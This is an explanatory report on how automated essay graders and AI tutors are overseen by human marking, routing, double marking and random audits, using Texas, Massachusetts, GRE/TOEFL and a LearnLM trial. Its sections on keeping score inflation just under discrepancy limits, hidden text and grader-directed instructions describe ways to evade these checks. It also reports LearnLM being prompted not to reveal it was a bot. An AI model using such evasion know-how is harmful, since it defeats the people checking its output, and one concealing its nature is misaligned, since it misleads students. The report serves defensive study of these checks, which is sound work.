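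Sending an answer to a human marker whenever two different graders disagree is harder to get around, because the prober has to fool both graders in the same way. If one trick in a hundred fools each grader and their weaknesses are unrelated, only one in 10,000 fools both. But if half the tricks that fool the first grader also fool the second, one in 200 fools both, and the prober has to search only twice as long as with one grader. The graders therefore need to have different weaknesses. In the medical exam study, five models trained on the same examples did no better than one against an unfamiliar trick. Two graders will also disagree about many honest answers, and people have to mark those too.

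Schools can also check scores that are unusually high or that have risen suddenly. Suppose changes in honest students' scores between tests follow a bell curve, and the school checks every rise of more than two standard deviations. It will check about 2.3% of honest students, or 225 out of 9,900. A trick that adds three standard deviations will trigger a check 84% of the time, and one that adds one standard deviation will trigger it 16% of the time. Users who know about the check can settle for a smaller gain, or use the trick from the first test onwards to avoid a sudden rise, but the check still limits how much they can gain. Because it also flags honest students who have improved a lot, it should lead to another reading of the answer, not a penalty.

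### How Texas chooses answers for people to score

Texas sends some answers on its state tests, STAAR, to human scorers. In spring 2024, the reading tests had 16 short-answer questions and eight essay questions. The scoring engine processed 9.69 million answers, and people scored 28.2% of them, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the engine by its maker, Cambium Assessment.

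First, fixed rules give a zero to answers that hardly count as attempts, without sending them to a person. These include blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", answers mostly in Spanish, essays of eight words or fewer, and answers that mainly repeat the same text. An essay also gets a zero if at least 80% of it is copied from the reading passage or the question. About 10% of essays got a zero under these rules.

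The engine then sends some answers to people. In 2024, it sent about 930,000 chosen at random, 220,000 that were unusual in some way, and 1.59 million because its confidence was low. To calculate confidence, Cambium trained a statistical model to predict from the engine's outputs whether its score would match the final human score. Answers below the 10th percentile of confidence go to people, however likely their scores are to be wrong. The engine sent 16% of all answers for low confidence that year because Cambium retrained it on answers from the spring test, and both the old and new versions sent their least confident 10%.

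Human markers don't see the engine's score, and their score becomes the final one. Two people score every essay that reaches the ordinary markers. If their scores differ by more than a point on either part of the rubric, an expert decides the score.

The confidence figures do identify harder answers. On short answers, the engine matched the human score 87.1% of the time in the random sample and 72.5% in the low-confidence group. The low-confidence answers were harder for people too, but agreement between pairs of human markers fell less, from 84.8% to 78.9%.

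However, most disagreements between the engine and human markers were outside the low-confidence group. That group made up about 16% of short answers, and the engine disagreed with human markers on 27.5% of it, compared with 12.9% of short answers overall. By a rough calculation, routing by confidence reached only a little over a third of the disagreements, about half the proportion in the invented example above. Some of the disagreements must have been the human marker's mistake, so routing could have caught a larger share of the engine's real errors.

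The results also show where a model trained to defer might help. On one grade 7 and one grade 9 short-answer question, the engine matched the human score on low-confidence answers slightly more often than two people matched each other. Texas had people mark about 135,000 low-confidence answers to these two questions, with no clear gain in accuracy.

### Disputes over low scores

Texans have mainly complained that scores are too low. Texas Public Radio's *Most written responses on STAAR exams will be graded by a computer* (2024) reports that about 54% of Houston's fourth graders got a zero on the written part of the 2023 test, compared with about 5% in 2021. The engine can't have caused this, because Texas started using it in December 2023. But the number of zeros also jumped in the first round of tests that the engine scored, which state officials attributed partly to the many students retaking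 the exam. The Texas Education Agency then let districts find out how many of their zeros were for blank essays, how many came from the rules for unusual answers, and how many were for essays with text that simply scored zero.

The 2024 data don't suggest that the engine is harsher than human markers. In the random sample, the engine gave fewer zeros for ideas than human markers did on each of the eight essay questions. The sample excludes answers that the fixed rules had already given a zero. In grade 5, human markers gave a zero to 47% of essays and the engine gave a zero to 38%. These figures are for the spring test, so they can't show for certain what happened the previous December.

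Districts can ask for a person to rescore an answer. They made 2,758 such requests for reading tests in the spring of 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). The state raised more than 13,300 reading scores in 2026. The engine had originally given 58% of those scores and people 42%, though people scored only 28% of answers in 2024. This isn't evidence that people are worse markers than the engine, because people get the answers that are hardest to score and the districts chose which tests to submit.

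Rescoring results varied a lot between districts. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests, and 34% received a higher score. In KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026), the Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City district reports changes to 133 of its 452 tests in grades 3 to 8, but to only 11 of 145 high-school English tests. Northside submitted 60 tests, and three reached a higher performance level.

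A higher score after rescoring doesn't prove that the engine was wrong. A Texas judge, Scott Brister, made this point in a 2025 opinion quoted by the Longview News-Journal, writing that a rescore shows whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right. Human markers often disagree with each other, and districts pick the essays most likely to gain from a second reading. Some scores would rise even if a person had given every first score. (A separate review this year raised about 27,200 students' scores on brief typed answers, but the engine had graded none of those, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026).)

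Since December 2025, Texas has also automatically sent essays on reading tests to people for rescoring when the student is one point short of the next performance level. A new law requires this from the 2027–28 school year, but the state started early, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. This process affected 23% of Northside's reading tests in grades 3 to 8. Some districts adjusted quickly. One submitted students who were two points away because the state now covered those one point away, an official there said in a Texas Tribune report republished by KSAT.

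In its latest account of the system, from October 2026, the agency describes a hybrid model in which human experts "drive the scoring". Its spokesperson, Jake Kobersky, said in the same Tribune report that scoring essays by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost another $15 to 20 million a year. The engine scored about 7 million answers on its own in the spring of 2024, so the extra cost would be at most two or three dollars per answer. State officials also stress that the engine doesn't learn from one answer to the next. Cambium's 2024 retraining is consistent with this because it happened once, on a fixed set of answers.

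A new assessment, the Student Success Tool, will replace STAAR from 2027–28, according to the Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

### What the Texas rules do about gaming

The Texas rules deal mainly with uncertainty. The technical report describes the engine's confidence figures and answer codes as ways to identify non-attempts, unusual answers and borderline ones. But some of the rules would also stop crude gaming. A student who pads an answer by pasting the same text over and over gets a zero, and so does one who copies nearly the whole essay from the passage. The copying rule doesn't catch an essay that is 70% copied, however, and it doesn't apply to short answers. Answers made up largely of unfamiliar words go to experts, who gave nearly all of them a zero in 2024.

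The rule closest to a check for confident errors sends essays with unusual scores to an expert. The engine combines two models, and the rule applies if their scores differ by more than a point, or if an essay is very short but scores above the minimum. In 2024, it applied to about 30,000 essays, or 0.9%. Experts gave these essays scores across the whole range, so the flag is far from proof of gaming. Both models learned from the same students' answers, so a trick that fools one is more likely to fool the other.

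Cambium had planned another model to recognise answers that human markers would reject as unscorable, for example because they were off topic. It couldn't build the model for many questions because the retraining sample contained too few such answers. The final version flagged answers to only three of the 24 questions, and nearly all the flagged answers were fourth-grade essays.

Rescoring does even less to limit gaming, because it is meant to correct scores that are too low. A district pays $50 for every test whose score doesn't improve, so it has no reason to submit an essay it thinks the engine scored too high. The automatic rescore covers students just below a performance level but not those just above it. A student who tricks the engine into a score just above the line therefore keeps the higher level, unless another rule sends the essay to a human marker.

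The random sample is the only part of the system that selects answers regardless of the engine's output. Texas uses it to check averages, among other things, and treats a question as a problem if the engine's mean score differs from the human mean by more than 0.15 standard deviations. The standard deviation on the six-point scale for ideas is about 2 points, so the limit is about 0.3 points. If a trick added 2 points to a score and the two means were otherwise equal, 15% of students could use it before the gap reached the limit.

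It isn't known whether any students do this. Students take the test once and don't see their scores until much later, so they have little chance to probe the engine. Schools have more opportunity, because they can teach the same approach to every class, and a stronger motive, because their ratings depend on the results. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, fears that automated scoring will push teachers towards formulaic writing that games the engine. Duncan Klussmann, an education professor at the University of Houston, raised a similar concern on Texas Public Radio, but he also recalled seeing formulaic five-paragraph essays about 15 years earlier, long before Texas used the engine. Neither gives evidence that formulaic writing has increased since. If it did, routing by confidence probably wouldn't send those essays to human markers, because they resemble many of the essays that the engine learned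 from.

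## Double marking and random checks

Routing by confidence misses tricks that the grader scores with high confidence, so people also have to read some of the high-confidence answers. An exam board can use double marking, in which the grader and a person both score every answer, or random checks, in which people mark a random sample.

### Averaging the scores or using the machine as a check

Zhang describes two forms of double marking. In contributory scoring, the final mark is an average of the human and machine scores, with equal or unequal weights. In confirmatory scoring, also called check scoring, only human scores count, and the machine's score is used to check whether one human score is enough. Both forms need a discrepancy limit. If the human and machine scores differ by more than this limit, another person reads the answer.

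The choice makes a big difference to gaming. Suppose an essay deserves a 3 on a scale from 1 to 6, and a human marker gives it a 3, but the student has used a trick that raises only the machine's score. If the gap between the two scores is above the limit, a second person also gives the essay a 3, which replaces the machine's score. The table shows the final mark.

| Machine score | Averaged, limit of 1 | Averaged, limit of 2 | Machine only as a check |
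|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the machine's score has a weight of w and the limit is t, an exploit can add up to wt to the mark without anyone noticing. With equal weights, that is t/2. With a weight of two-thirds and a limit of 2, it would be 1.33 points.

A trick that raises the AI score too far above the human score gains nothing, because the gap brings in another person to mark the essay. Zhang mentions an essay from the early e-rater experiment that repeated several paragraphs 37 times. E-rater gave it the highest possible score and human markers gave it the lowest, so any sensible limit on the gap would have caught it. A student who understands the rule would aim for a smaller increase, such as one point from moderate padding.

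The t/2 is measured from the mark the essay deserves, but the student can gain more than t/2 over the mark they would have received without the trick. If the machine would have given this essay a 2, the average would have been 2.5. A trick that raises the machine's score to 4 brings the average to 3.5, so the student gains a full point with a limit of 1.

When the machine is only a check, a trick that inflates its score doesn't raise a correct human score, but it can keep one that is too high from being caught. Say the marker wrongly gives the essay a 4. Without the trick, the machine would give it a 3, and a second person would be brought in who might lower the mark. If the trick raises the machine's score to 4, the two scores agree and the 4 stands. A student can't plan on this, because it depends on the marker mistakenly scoring the essay too high.

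All this assumes that the marker scores the essay independently. Markers who can see the machine's score may be swayed by it.

### How the TOEFL and the GRE used e-rater

According to Zhang, in 2013 ETS averaged e-rater's score with human scores on the TOEFL, its English test for university applicants. On the GRE, ETS used e-rater only to check the human scores.

TOEFL Resources, a test-preparation tutor's blog, quotes ETS's rules for TOEFL essays, which were scored from 0 to 5. If the human and AI scores differed by 1.5 points or more, a second human marked the essay. The final score was the average of all three, unless one was more than 1.5 points away from the others, in which case ETS discarded that score.

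If an essay deserves a 3, an e-rater score of 4.4 would raise its average to 3.7. A score of 4.5 would trigger a second reading, and the average would be 3.5. A score of 5 would be discarded. A trick therefore works best when it raises the e-rater score to just below 4.5.

The blogger calculates that a student could gain up to 2.25 points out of 30 in the writing section by using memorised text in one of its two tasks, without triggering a second reading. He halves the 1.5-point limit twice, once for the human score and once for the other task, and converts the result to the 30-point scale. Nobody measured how much memorised text added to real scores. But the threat is realistic, because tutors, by his account, teach stock sentences that fit most questions and make up 15 to 20% of an essay. He adds that ETS licensed e-rater to a Chinese test-preparation website, which lets students there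 experiment with it cheaply.

The GRE rule was much stricter. If e-rater's score, rounded to a whole number, didn't match the first human score, a second person read the essay. The final score was then the average of the two human scores, as Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) explain. *Behind the Scenes* (2018), by the test-preparation company PowerScore, gives the limit as half a point, which is nearly the same. If the human score is 3, an e-rater score of 3.4 rounds to 3 and matches, while 3.6 rounds to 4 and doesn't.

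On average, e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China over half a point higher than human raters did. If ETS averaged the two scores, this gap would raise the final score by about a quarter of a point, but it has no effect when e-rater only checks the human score.

It is unclear how long the GRE kept this rule. In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for averaging e-rater's score into the mark. In a passage the blog quotes, Perelman writes that e-rater provides half of the final GRE score. If ETS did start averaging but kept the half-point limit, an exploit could add at most a quarter of a point to a correctly marked essay, so it would matter little whether the machine's score counts.

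The evidence for check scoring mostly concerns how well e-rater can replace a second human marker on ordinary essays. PowerScore reports that one human marker plus e-rater leads to the same GRE writing score as two or more human markers about 98% of the time. More than 655,000 people took the GRE in 2012 and wrote two essays each, so e-rater could save up to 1.3 million human readings a year. But the other 2% would be about 13,000 people with a different score. The 98% figure is also nearly useless as evidence about gaming, as is Pearson's correlation of 0.95 between old and new scores.

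A narrower limit means more human marking. PowerScore, citing a 2012 ETS report, says that about 5% of essays on one of the two GRE tasks had a gap of more than one point. A one-point limit would therefore send one in twenty of those essays to another person, and the GRE's narrower limit must have sent far more.

More recent double marking also varies. In the Pearson test, any response whose two scores differ goes to a second person. According to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, an AI grader and a person both score every tenth-grade English essay on the state test, but the document doesn't give a limit on how far apart the two scores can be.

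### Random checks as a deterrent

Having people mark 10% of answers costs a tenth as much as having them mark everything, and it can still be risky for someone who uses a trick often. If a school checks a share a of answers at random, a user who submits m exploited answers has at least one of them checked with probability

$$1-(1-a)^m$$

With a = 10%, the probability is 10% for one answer, 65% for ten and 96% for thirty. Random checks therefore protect a course with many short exercises better than they protect an exam with a single essay.

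A marker who reads an exploited answer may not recognise the trick. If markers recognise it with probability d, the chance of being caught on each answer falls from a to ad. If d is one half, the user with ten exploited answers has a 40% chance of being caught.

Let G be the gain from an exploited answer that nobody recognises, and P the penalty for being caught, on top of losing the gain. The user expects to lose when ad × P is greater than (1 − ad) × G. Solving for the share of answers to check gives

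$$a > \frac{G}{d\,(G+P)}$$

If a trick adds 5 marks to a course grade and being caught costs 45 marks, the fraction G/(G + P) is 10%. A school whose markers always recognise the trick has to check more than 10% of answers. If they recognise it only half the time, it has to check more than 20%. (This leaves out the effort of finding and using the trick, so somewhat fewer checks may be enough.)

If a school only corrects the inflated scores it finds, P is zero and students have nothing to lose by trying. The school would then have to check more than 1/d of all answers, which is impossible because 1/d is at least 100%. Tricks that people seldom recognise cause a similar problem. If markers recognised only one in twenty, the school in the example would have to check 200% of answers.

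In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model of audits, users respond only to the probability of a check multiplied by the size of the penalty. Checking very few answers and punishing severely can therefore deter users as well as frequent checks with mild penalties, and may cost less. But honest people whom a checker wrongly accuses also suffer the penalty. In the model, an organisation that ignores this harm prefers harsh penalties and few checks, while a planner who cares about everyone prefers milder penalties and more checks.

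Extra checks also harm honest users. If a school checks 20% of 9,900 honest answers and wrongly flags 1% of those it reads, about 20 honest students lose 45 marks each. If 20% is enough to deter gaming, checking 40% would double the number of false accusations without deterring any more gaming. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best level of checking is the lowest one that deters gaming. When people differ in how much they stand to lose, the best uniform rate deters only some of them, so a little remaining gaming doesn't mean that the checks have failed.

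### Choosing which answers to check

The condition above applies only if users can't tell which answers will be checked. If a teacher always reads the first of three essays, students can safely use a trick in the other two. The school can publish the overall rate of checks, and users must know roughly what it is to be deterred, but the school should choose which answers to check after everyone has submitted.

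It is hard to judge how well human marking of 10% of essays limits gaming without knowing how the 10% is chosen. In Rhode Island's 2025 state test, a version of Project Essay Grade scored the essays, and people scored the 10% on which its confidence was lowest, according to the Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report*. An essay that tricked the program into a confident score would therefore reach a person only if the separate screening for problems such as off-topic answers happened to catch it.

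Audit theory supports choosing at random, with some refinements. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) models an agency that allocates a resource, such as housing for homeless people, based partly on what applicants report about themselves. The agency can verify only a limited number of reports. Applicants it catches lying lose the resource and pay a fine.

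When everyone above a certain score gets the resource, the best policy is to give all applicants who could have benefited from lying the same chance of an audit. If the agency audited some kinds of lie less often than others, applicants would simply tell those lies. With a resource worth 1, a fine of c and an audit probability of φ, an applicant gains from lying

$$1-(1+c)\,\varphi$$

This falls to zero when φ = 1/(1 + c), which is the earlier condition with G = 1, P = c and markers who always recognise a trick.

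For an exam with a pass mark, people should check only answers that passed, because a failed answer gained nothing from a trick. If 4,000 of 10,000 answers pass, 1,000 random checks give each passing answer a 25% chance of being read, compared with 10% if the checks were drawn from all the answers. But nobody then finds the honest answers that the grader wrongly failed. On a scale where every point counts, even a 2 could be an inflated 1, so the school would have to sample from nearly all answers above the bottom score. It should also check high scores more often, since they may be inflated by more.

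The problem is harder when only the top k applicants get the resource, because each person's chances depend on what others report. Estornell and colleagues prove that auditing the winners at random is then only approximately optimal. If there are B audits and the penalty for being caught is c times the resource's value, the gain from lying, measured in the same units, is at most 1 − (1 + c)B/k higher than under the best policy, or no higher if this is negative. If a contest awards 100 scholarships and the penalty is worth four scholarships, nobody can expect to gain from lying when there are 20 audits. With 10 audits, the gain is at most half a scholarship higher than under the best policy.

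Two of the model's assumptions don't fit graders well. In the model, lying takes no effort, but most tricks take some, which helps the school. An audit in the model also always exposes a lie, but markers miss some tricks, so the school needs more checks than the formula gives.

### What a clean sample rules out

Random checks also help a school estimate how common gaming is. If a share r of answers contains an exploit that markers would recognise, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when r is about 3/n, so a school that finds no exploits in n checks can be 95% confident that the rate is below that.

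If people check 1,000 answers and find no exploits, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30 exploited answers in every 10,000. A teacher who checks 20 answers and finds nothing can rule out only rates above about 14%. People would have to check about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding a trick that one student in a thousand uses. A state can easily check that many, but a single school might never find the trick.

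These limits apply only to exploits that people recognise. If markers recognise half of them, the limit after a thousand clean checks doubles to 0.6%. A school usually doesn't know this proportion, but it could measure it by mixing gamed answers into the markers' work and counting how many they recognise. Rhode Island monitors its human markers in a similar way. About 5% of the essays each marker scores already have known scores, and they look the same as the others.

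Finding one exploit can be far more useful than correcting one score, because once people know what the trick looks like, they can search all the other answers for it.

### A scoring fault in Massachusetts

In 2025, a fault in automated scoring gave the wrong score to about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts state test (MCAS). State officials described the fault only as a technical issue. The incident is a useful test of how well human sampling finds errors, although it was not an attack. In grades 3 to 8, the automated grader gives each essay its first score and people also score 10% of the essays, according to the state education department (DESE).

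An elementary school teacher in Lowell discovered the problem in mid-July, after the state had sent out preliminary results so districts could report mistakes. According to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), an assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, then reread three essays. Two scores seemed to be off, one by one point and the other by two. The third essay had received a zero out of seven, and she gave it a six. The testing contractor, Cognia, rescored the affected essays, and the state considered the issue resolved by early August.

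It is unclear how many students' results changed. The article reports an average of one or two students in each of 145 affected districts, or between 145 and 290 students in total, but 1,400 essays in 145 districts is nearly ten per district. Perhaps most of the corrections were too small to change a student's reported result, or one of the figures is wrong.

The number of essays people scored was probably not the problem, although Crocker-Roberge suggested that 10% might not be enough for such an important test. The fault affected 0.19% of essays, so a random sample of about 1,600 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of them. People scored about 75,000, which should have included about 140 affected essays if they were chosen at random.

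Either the sample wasn't random, or people scored the misgraded essays correctly and nobody followed up on the differences from the AI's scores. The state's published rules don't explain how it chooses the 10%. But even in a random sample, 140 misgraded essays would have been easy to overlook, because human markers and AI graders often disagree. If they differed on one essay in five, the sample would contain 15,000 disagreements, and the fault would account for less than 1% of them.

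Averages would not have revealed the fault either, since the state's mean would have fallen by only about 0.01 points even if every affected essay had lost six points. Requiring someone to investigate every gap of more than three points would probably have worked much better, because a zero on an essay that deserves a six is hard to explain as ordinary disagreement. It would still have missed errors of one or two points, like those in the other two essays.

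Even a well-run random check directly corrects only the scores in the sample. In this case, about 1,260 essays would have kept their wrong scores until somebody found the cause. Double marking gives people a chance to correct every essay's score, even if nobody knows what went wrong.

The errors in Lowell were discovered because a teacher questioned the scores. Users have no reason to report a score they raised with a trick, so random checks matter even more for finding exploits than for finding errors like these.

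### What each design costs

This comparison of costs uses the invented set of 10,000 answers from the discussion of routing. The grader gives the wrong score to 990 honest answers and confidently overmarks 100 exploited ones. A human mark costs $2 and is always correct. In full double marking, a second person reads every answer where the grader and the first person disagree, and only human scores count.

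| Design | Human marks | Cost | Honest errors left | Exploits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 0 | $0 | 990 | 100 |
| Routing the least confident 20% | 2,000 | $4,000 | 290 | 100 |
| Random check of 20% | 2,000 | $4,000 | 792 | 80 |
| Routing 20%, then a random check of 20% of the rest | 3,600 | $7,200 | 232 | 80 |
| Full double marking | 11,090 | $22,180 | 0 | 0 |

Routing is the cheapest way to correct honest errors, at just under $6 each. Adding the random check costs another $3,200 and corrects 78 more answers, or $41 each. That is poor value if correcting scores is the only aim, but the table leaves out any effect the checks have on users' behaviour. With the penalty from the earlier example, and markers who always recognise the trick, a 20% check is twice the rate needed to deter it. If all 100 users then answer honestly and get the right scores, the random check prevents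 or corrects 158 errors for the same $3,200, or about $20 each.

Moving from the combined design to full double marking costs another $14,980 and removes the remaining 312 errors, at $48 each. This is worthwhile for an exam where a wrong score does $100 of harm, but not for a test where it does $20. If the exam board averaged the two scores instead of using the human one, it would pay nearly as much but leave every error below the discrepancy limit partly uncorrected.

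Real markers make mistakes too, so full double marking would leave some errors, and the true cost of removing each one would be higher. It would also take longer. According to KSAT, Texas officials object to scoring every essay by hand partly because districts would get their results later.

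## How well people check an AI's marks and messages

Double marking and random checks protect a test only if the human marker judges the essay independently. If a marker glances at an essay, sees that the AI grader gave it a 5 and enters a 5, the exam board pays $2 and gets no extra protection. Human tutors who supervise an AI tutor's messages can fail in the same way, by approving whatever it drafts.

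### Marks that drift towards the AI's score

Anchoring is the tendency to make judgements close to a number one has already seen, and automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output uncritically. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured anchoring in pathology, where participants made assessments with and without advice from an AI. With the advice, their assessments moved systematically towards the AI's output, whether this made them more or less accurate. The effect seemed stronger under time pressure.

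The size of the effect may not carry over to marking, because marking an essay is different from examining a tissue sample. The trials of combined marking described earlier don't show whether it does, because markers in Pearson's field test couldn't see the detector's labels, and Karjus and colleagues expected people to catch injected text but didn't test it. Researchers could test this directly by giving some teachers real answers with the grader's scores, including a few deliberately wrong ones, and giving other teachers the same answers without scores.

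A simple model shows why the result would matter. Let h be the mark a person would give without seeing the grader's score, a the grader's score, and λ the share of the distance between them that the person moves. The person's mark is then

$$m = h + \lambda\,(a-h)$$

Anchoring raises the mark of an answer that the grader has scored too high. It also shrinks the gap between the two scores to (1 − λ)(a − h), so fewer inflated scores exceed the limit that would bring in a second person. If that limit is t, a trick can inflate the grader's score by up to t/(1 − λ) without a second person checking it. The table gives the results for a limit of one point, assuming the marker would otherwise have given the right mark.

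| Pull (λ) | Largest inflation that avoids a second reading | Added to the final mark if scores are averaged | Added if only the human mark counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind marking) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

If markers move halfway towards the grader's score, averaging lets through three times as much inflation as it does under blind marking. Using the grader only as a check then lets through a full point, whereas under blind marking it adds nothing to a correct human mark. These values of λ are invented, and the model applies only to moderate inflation because people probably ignore an obviously absurd score.

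Anchoring on the AI grader's score can make human markers more accurate when answers are honest. Suppose the marker's errors and the grader's are unrelated, and both have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If the marker always moves halfway towards the grader's score, the standard deviation of the marker's errors falls to about 0.42 points. But when a trick inflates the grader's score by two points, the same habit adds a full point to the marker's score. A school that compared marking with and without the grader's score only on honest answers would conclude that markers should see it.

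Anchoring also inflates the usual measures of accuracy. When human markers can see the AI grader's scores, exact agreement and kappa go up even if the grader has not improved. A developer who then uses those marks to evaluate or retrain the grader is partly testing or training it on its own scores.

### Marking before seeing the score

Texas avoids this by not showing its human scorers the engine's score. A school could also have the teacher mark each answer without seeing the AI grader's score, and reveal that score only if the two differ. The teacher could then change the mark and give a reason, and the school would keep both versions. Comparing the scores could still catch slips, such as a page the teacher skipped, without influencing the first mark.

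To check an AI grader's marks, a teacher has to read every answer properly, so the grader saves little or no time. Suppose it takes four minutes to mark an answer from scratch and one minute to approve a suggested mark. Approving the marks for a class of 30 saves an hour and a half, but if one minute isn't enough to read an answer, the teacher has saved that time by not checking.

Evidence about what teachers do with the time AI grading saves comes mostly from their own reports. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), teachers valued quick initial feedback and a shorter turnaround. One engineering teacher compared the software to a new teaching assistant and added, "I still review and make final grading decisions." That may well be true even if the teacher nearly always accepts the AI's grade. Students also did some checking. One teacher recalled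 them asking whether a grade was accurate, though few would question one that was too high.

A school can measure how well its teachers check AI scores by planting wrong ones. If it attaches inflated AI scores to 50 answers and teachers correct 30 of them, they catch about 60% of inflated scores, give or take 14 percentage points. The school has to correct the other 20 before releasing the results. Testing companies mix essays with known scores into their markers' work, but this doesn't measure how well markers check AI scores unless the essays come with a wrong AI score attached.

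### When a warning label helps

A warning that an answer may be gamed can help a marker more than a score does, because it can point to something the marker can check. Pearson's markers often give an unfamiliar template the benefit of the doubt, and a warning that included the matching passages would let them see the evidence. Without evidence, they can only trust the warning or ignore it. Either kind of warning can also do harm if markers assume that answers without one are honest.

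Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are gamed, and a marker without help would recognise half of them. A detector flags 12 of the gamed answers and 10 honest ones. If the marker treats each flag as a reason to look closely, they might confirm all 12 gamed answers, clear eight of the 10 honest ones, and still find half of the eight gamed answers that the detector missed.

| How the marker works | Gamed answers found, out of 20 | Honest answers penalised |
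|---|---|---|
| No labels | 10 | 0 |
| Labels, with a judgement of every answer | 16 | 2 |
| Follows the labels | 12 | 10 |
| Follows the labels, and the trick is new to the detector | 0 | 10 |

The same label can improve detection by 60% or eliminate it, depending on the marker's habits and whether the detector recognizes the trick. A school can reduce the risk by showing the label only after the marker has given a first mark.

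### What people notice and what they miss

People are good at catching nonsense. Human markers caught it in the essays that ETS's BABEL detector flagged and in essays with added song lyrics. They should notice a visible instruction to the AI grader just as easily if they read that far, but they are less likely to do so if they have already seen a plausible score and are only confirming it.

Careful reading doesn't help markers catch hidden text, because it doesn't appear on their screens. The AI grader still receives it when software extracts the text from the file. A school can make hidden text visible to markers by accepting answers only in a plain text box, or by showing markers exactly the text that the grader received.

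Handwritten exams also prevent students from hiding text, so the instructor would be able to see any instruction a student wrote to the AI grader. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) compared human and GPT grading of 70 such exams, each with six essay questions.

Mistakes in fluent writing are harder to spot than nonsense. If a student explains anaemia in confident, well-organised prose but gets one step of the biology wrong, a marker has to know the subject and follow the argument to notice. Someone reading for a general impression may miss the error, especially if the AI grader's 9 out of 10 appears next to the answer. A second human marker who reads the same way wouldn't help much.

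Markers also get tired. The sociology study cites Birkelund (2014), who found that markers' evaluations were inconsistent before and after lunch. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association, a professional body for assessment technology, calls fatigue, inconsistency and "marker drift" (a gradual change in a marker's standards) well understood. If time pressure affects markers as it did in the pathology study, someone hurrying through the end of a batch will rely on the AI grader most when their own judgement is weakest. An exam board can give each marker the answers in a different random order, so that the same candidates don't always come last, and can plant wrong scores late in the batch as well as early.

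The association takes these weaknesses as a reason to use more AI. It points to a project in which software's marks matched moderated benchmark marks on more than 91% of tens of thousands of responses, and uncertain ones were sent to people. This is a reasonable argument for honest answers, since an AI grader doesn't get tired. But using more AI doesn't help when the AI grader confidently scores a trick answer and a tired human marker then approves the score.

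### Human tutors who approve every message

Supervising an AI tutor is harder than checking marks in one respect, because the student is waiting for a reply. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (McKee, Groot and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of such supervision, run by Google and Eedi, a British online mathematics platform. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools.

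Students worked through short units of multiple-choice questions. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform gave them help and then asked the same question again. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a pre-written hint about their mistake and 74 to receive tutoring by chat. For each chat session, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM, a Google model trained further for teaching.

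LearnLM's prompt contained the question, the student's wrong answer, an explanation of the likely misconception and, in the published example, the worked solution. The model was instructed to ask short guiding questions and not to give the answer. A human tutor, one of 17 qualified teachers, read each draft and approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw a reply.

The human tutors approved 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts (74.4%) unchanged. They approved 76.4% if we include drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. The table shows how students did afterwards, adjusted for their earlier performance.

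| Help the student received | Same question right on the second try | First question of the next unit right |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Supervised LearnLM and human tutors alone were both far better than hints at getting students to correct their mistake. Performance on a new topic, shown in the second column, is the better test of learning, because a student who has been told an answer can repeat it a minute later but can't use it on a new topic. Students did 5.5 percentage points better on this test with supervised LearnLM than with a human tutor alone. McKee and colleagues estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was really better, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

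No students used LearnLM without supervision, so the trial can't show what the human tutors added. The tutors' edits are some evidence that they read LearnLM's drafts. They changed a quarter of the drafts, and the median change was 59 characters, more than a cursory edit.

The evidence that LearnLM makes few errors is weaker than it looks. McKee and colleagues report only five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts, and no harmful content. In one of the five, LearnLM misquoted the option the student had chosen, and in another it inserted stray Chinese characters. Although the paper describes an audit of every message, the review that found these errors covered only the 926 drafts that human tutors had edited or rewritten. Any error a tutor overlooked would be among the 2,691 drafts approved unchanged. If 1% of those contained a mistake, 27 wrong messages would have reached students without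 being counted. If an independent reader had checked 300 randomly chosen approved drafts and found no errors, that would have ruled out an error rate much above 1%.

The researchers don't report testing what happens when students deliberately try to extract answers. Supervision should be a strong defence, because a person would have to approve any message that gave the answer away. Students also had less reason than usual to try tricks that work on language models. Although they knew that tutors might use AI, the screen looked the same whether or not LearnLM was drafting the messages, and LearnLM was prompted not to reveal that it was a bot.

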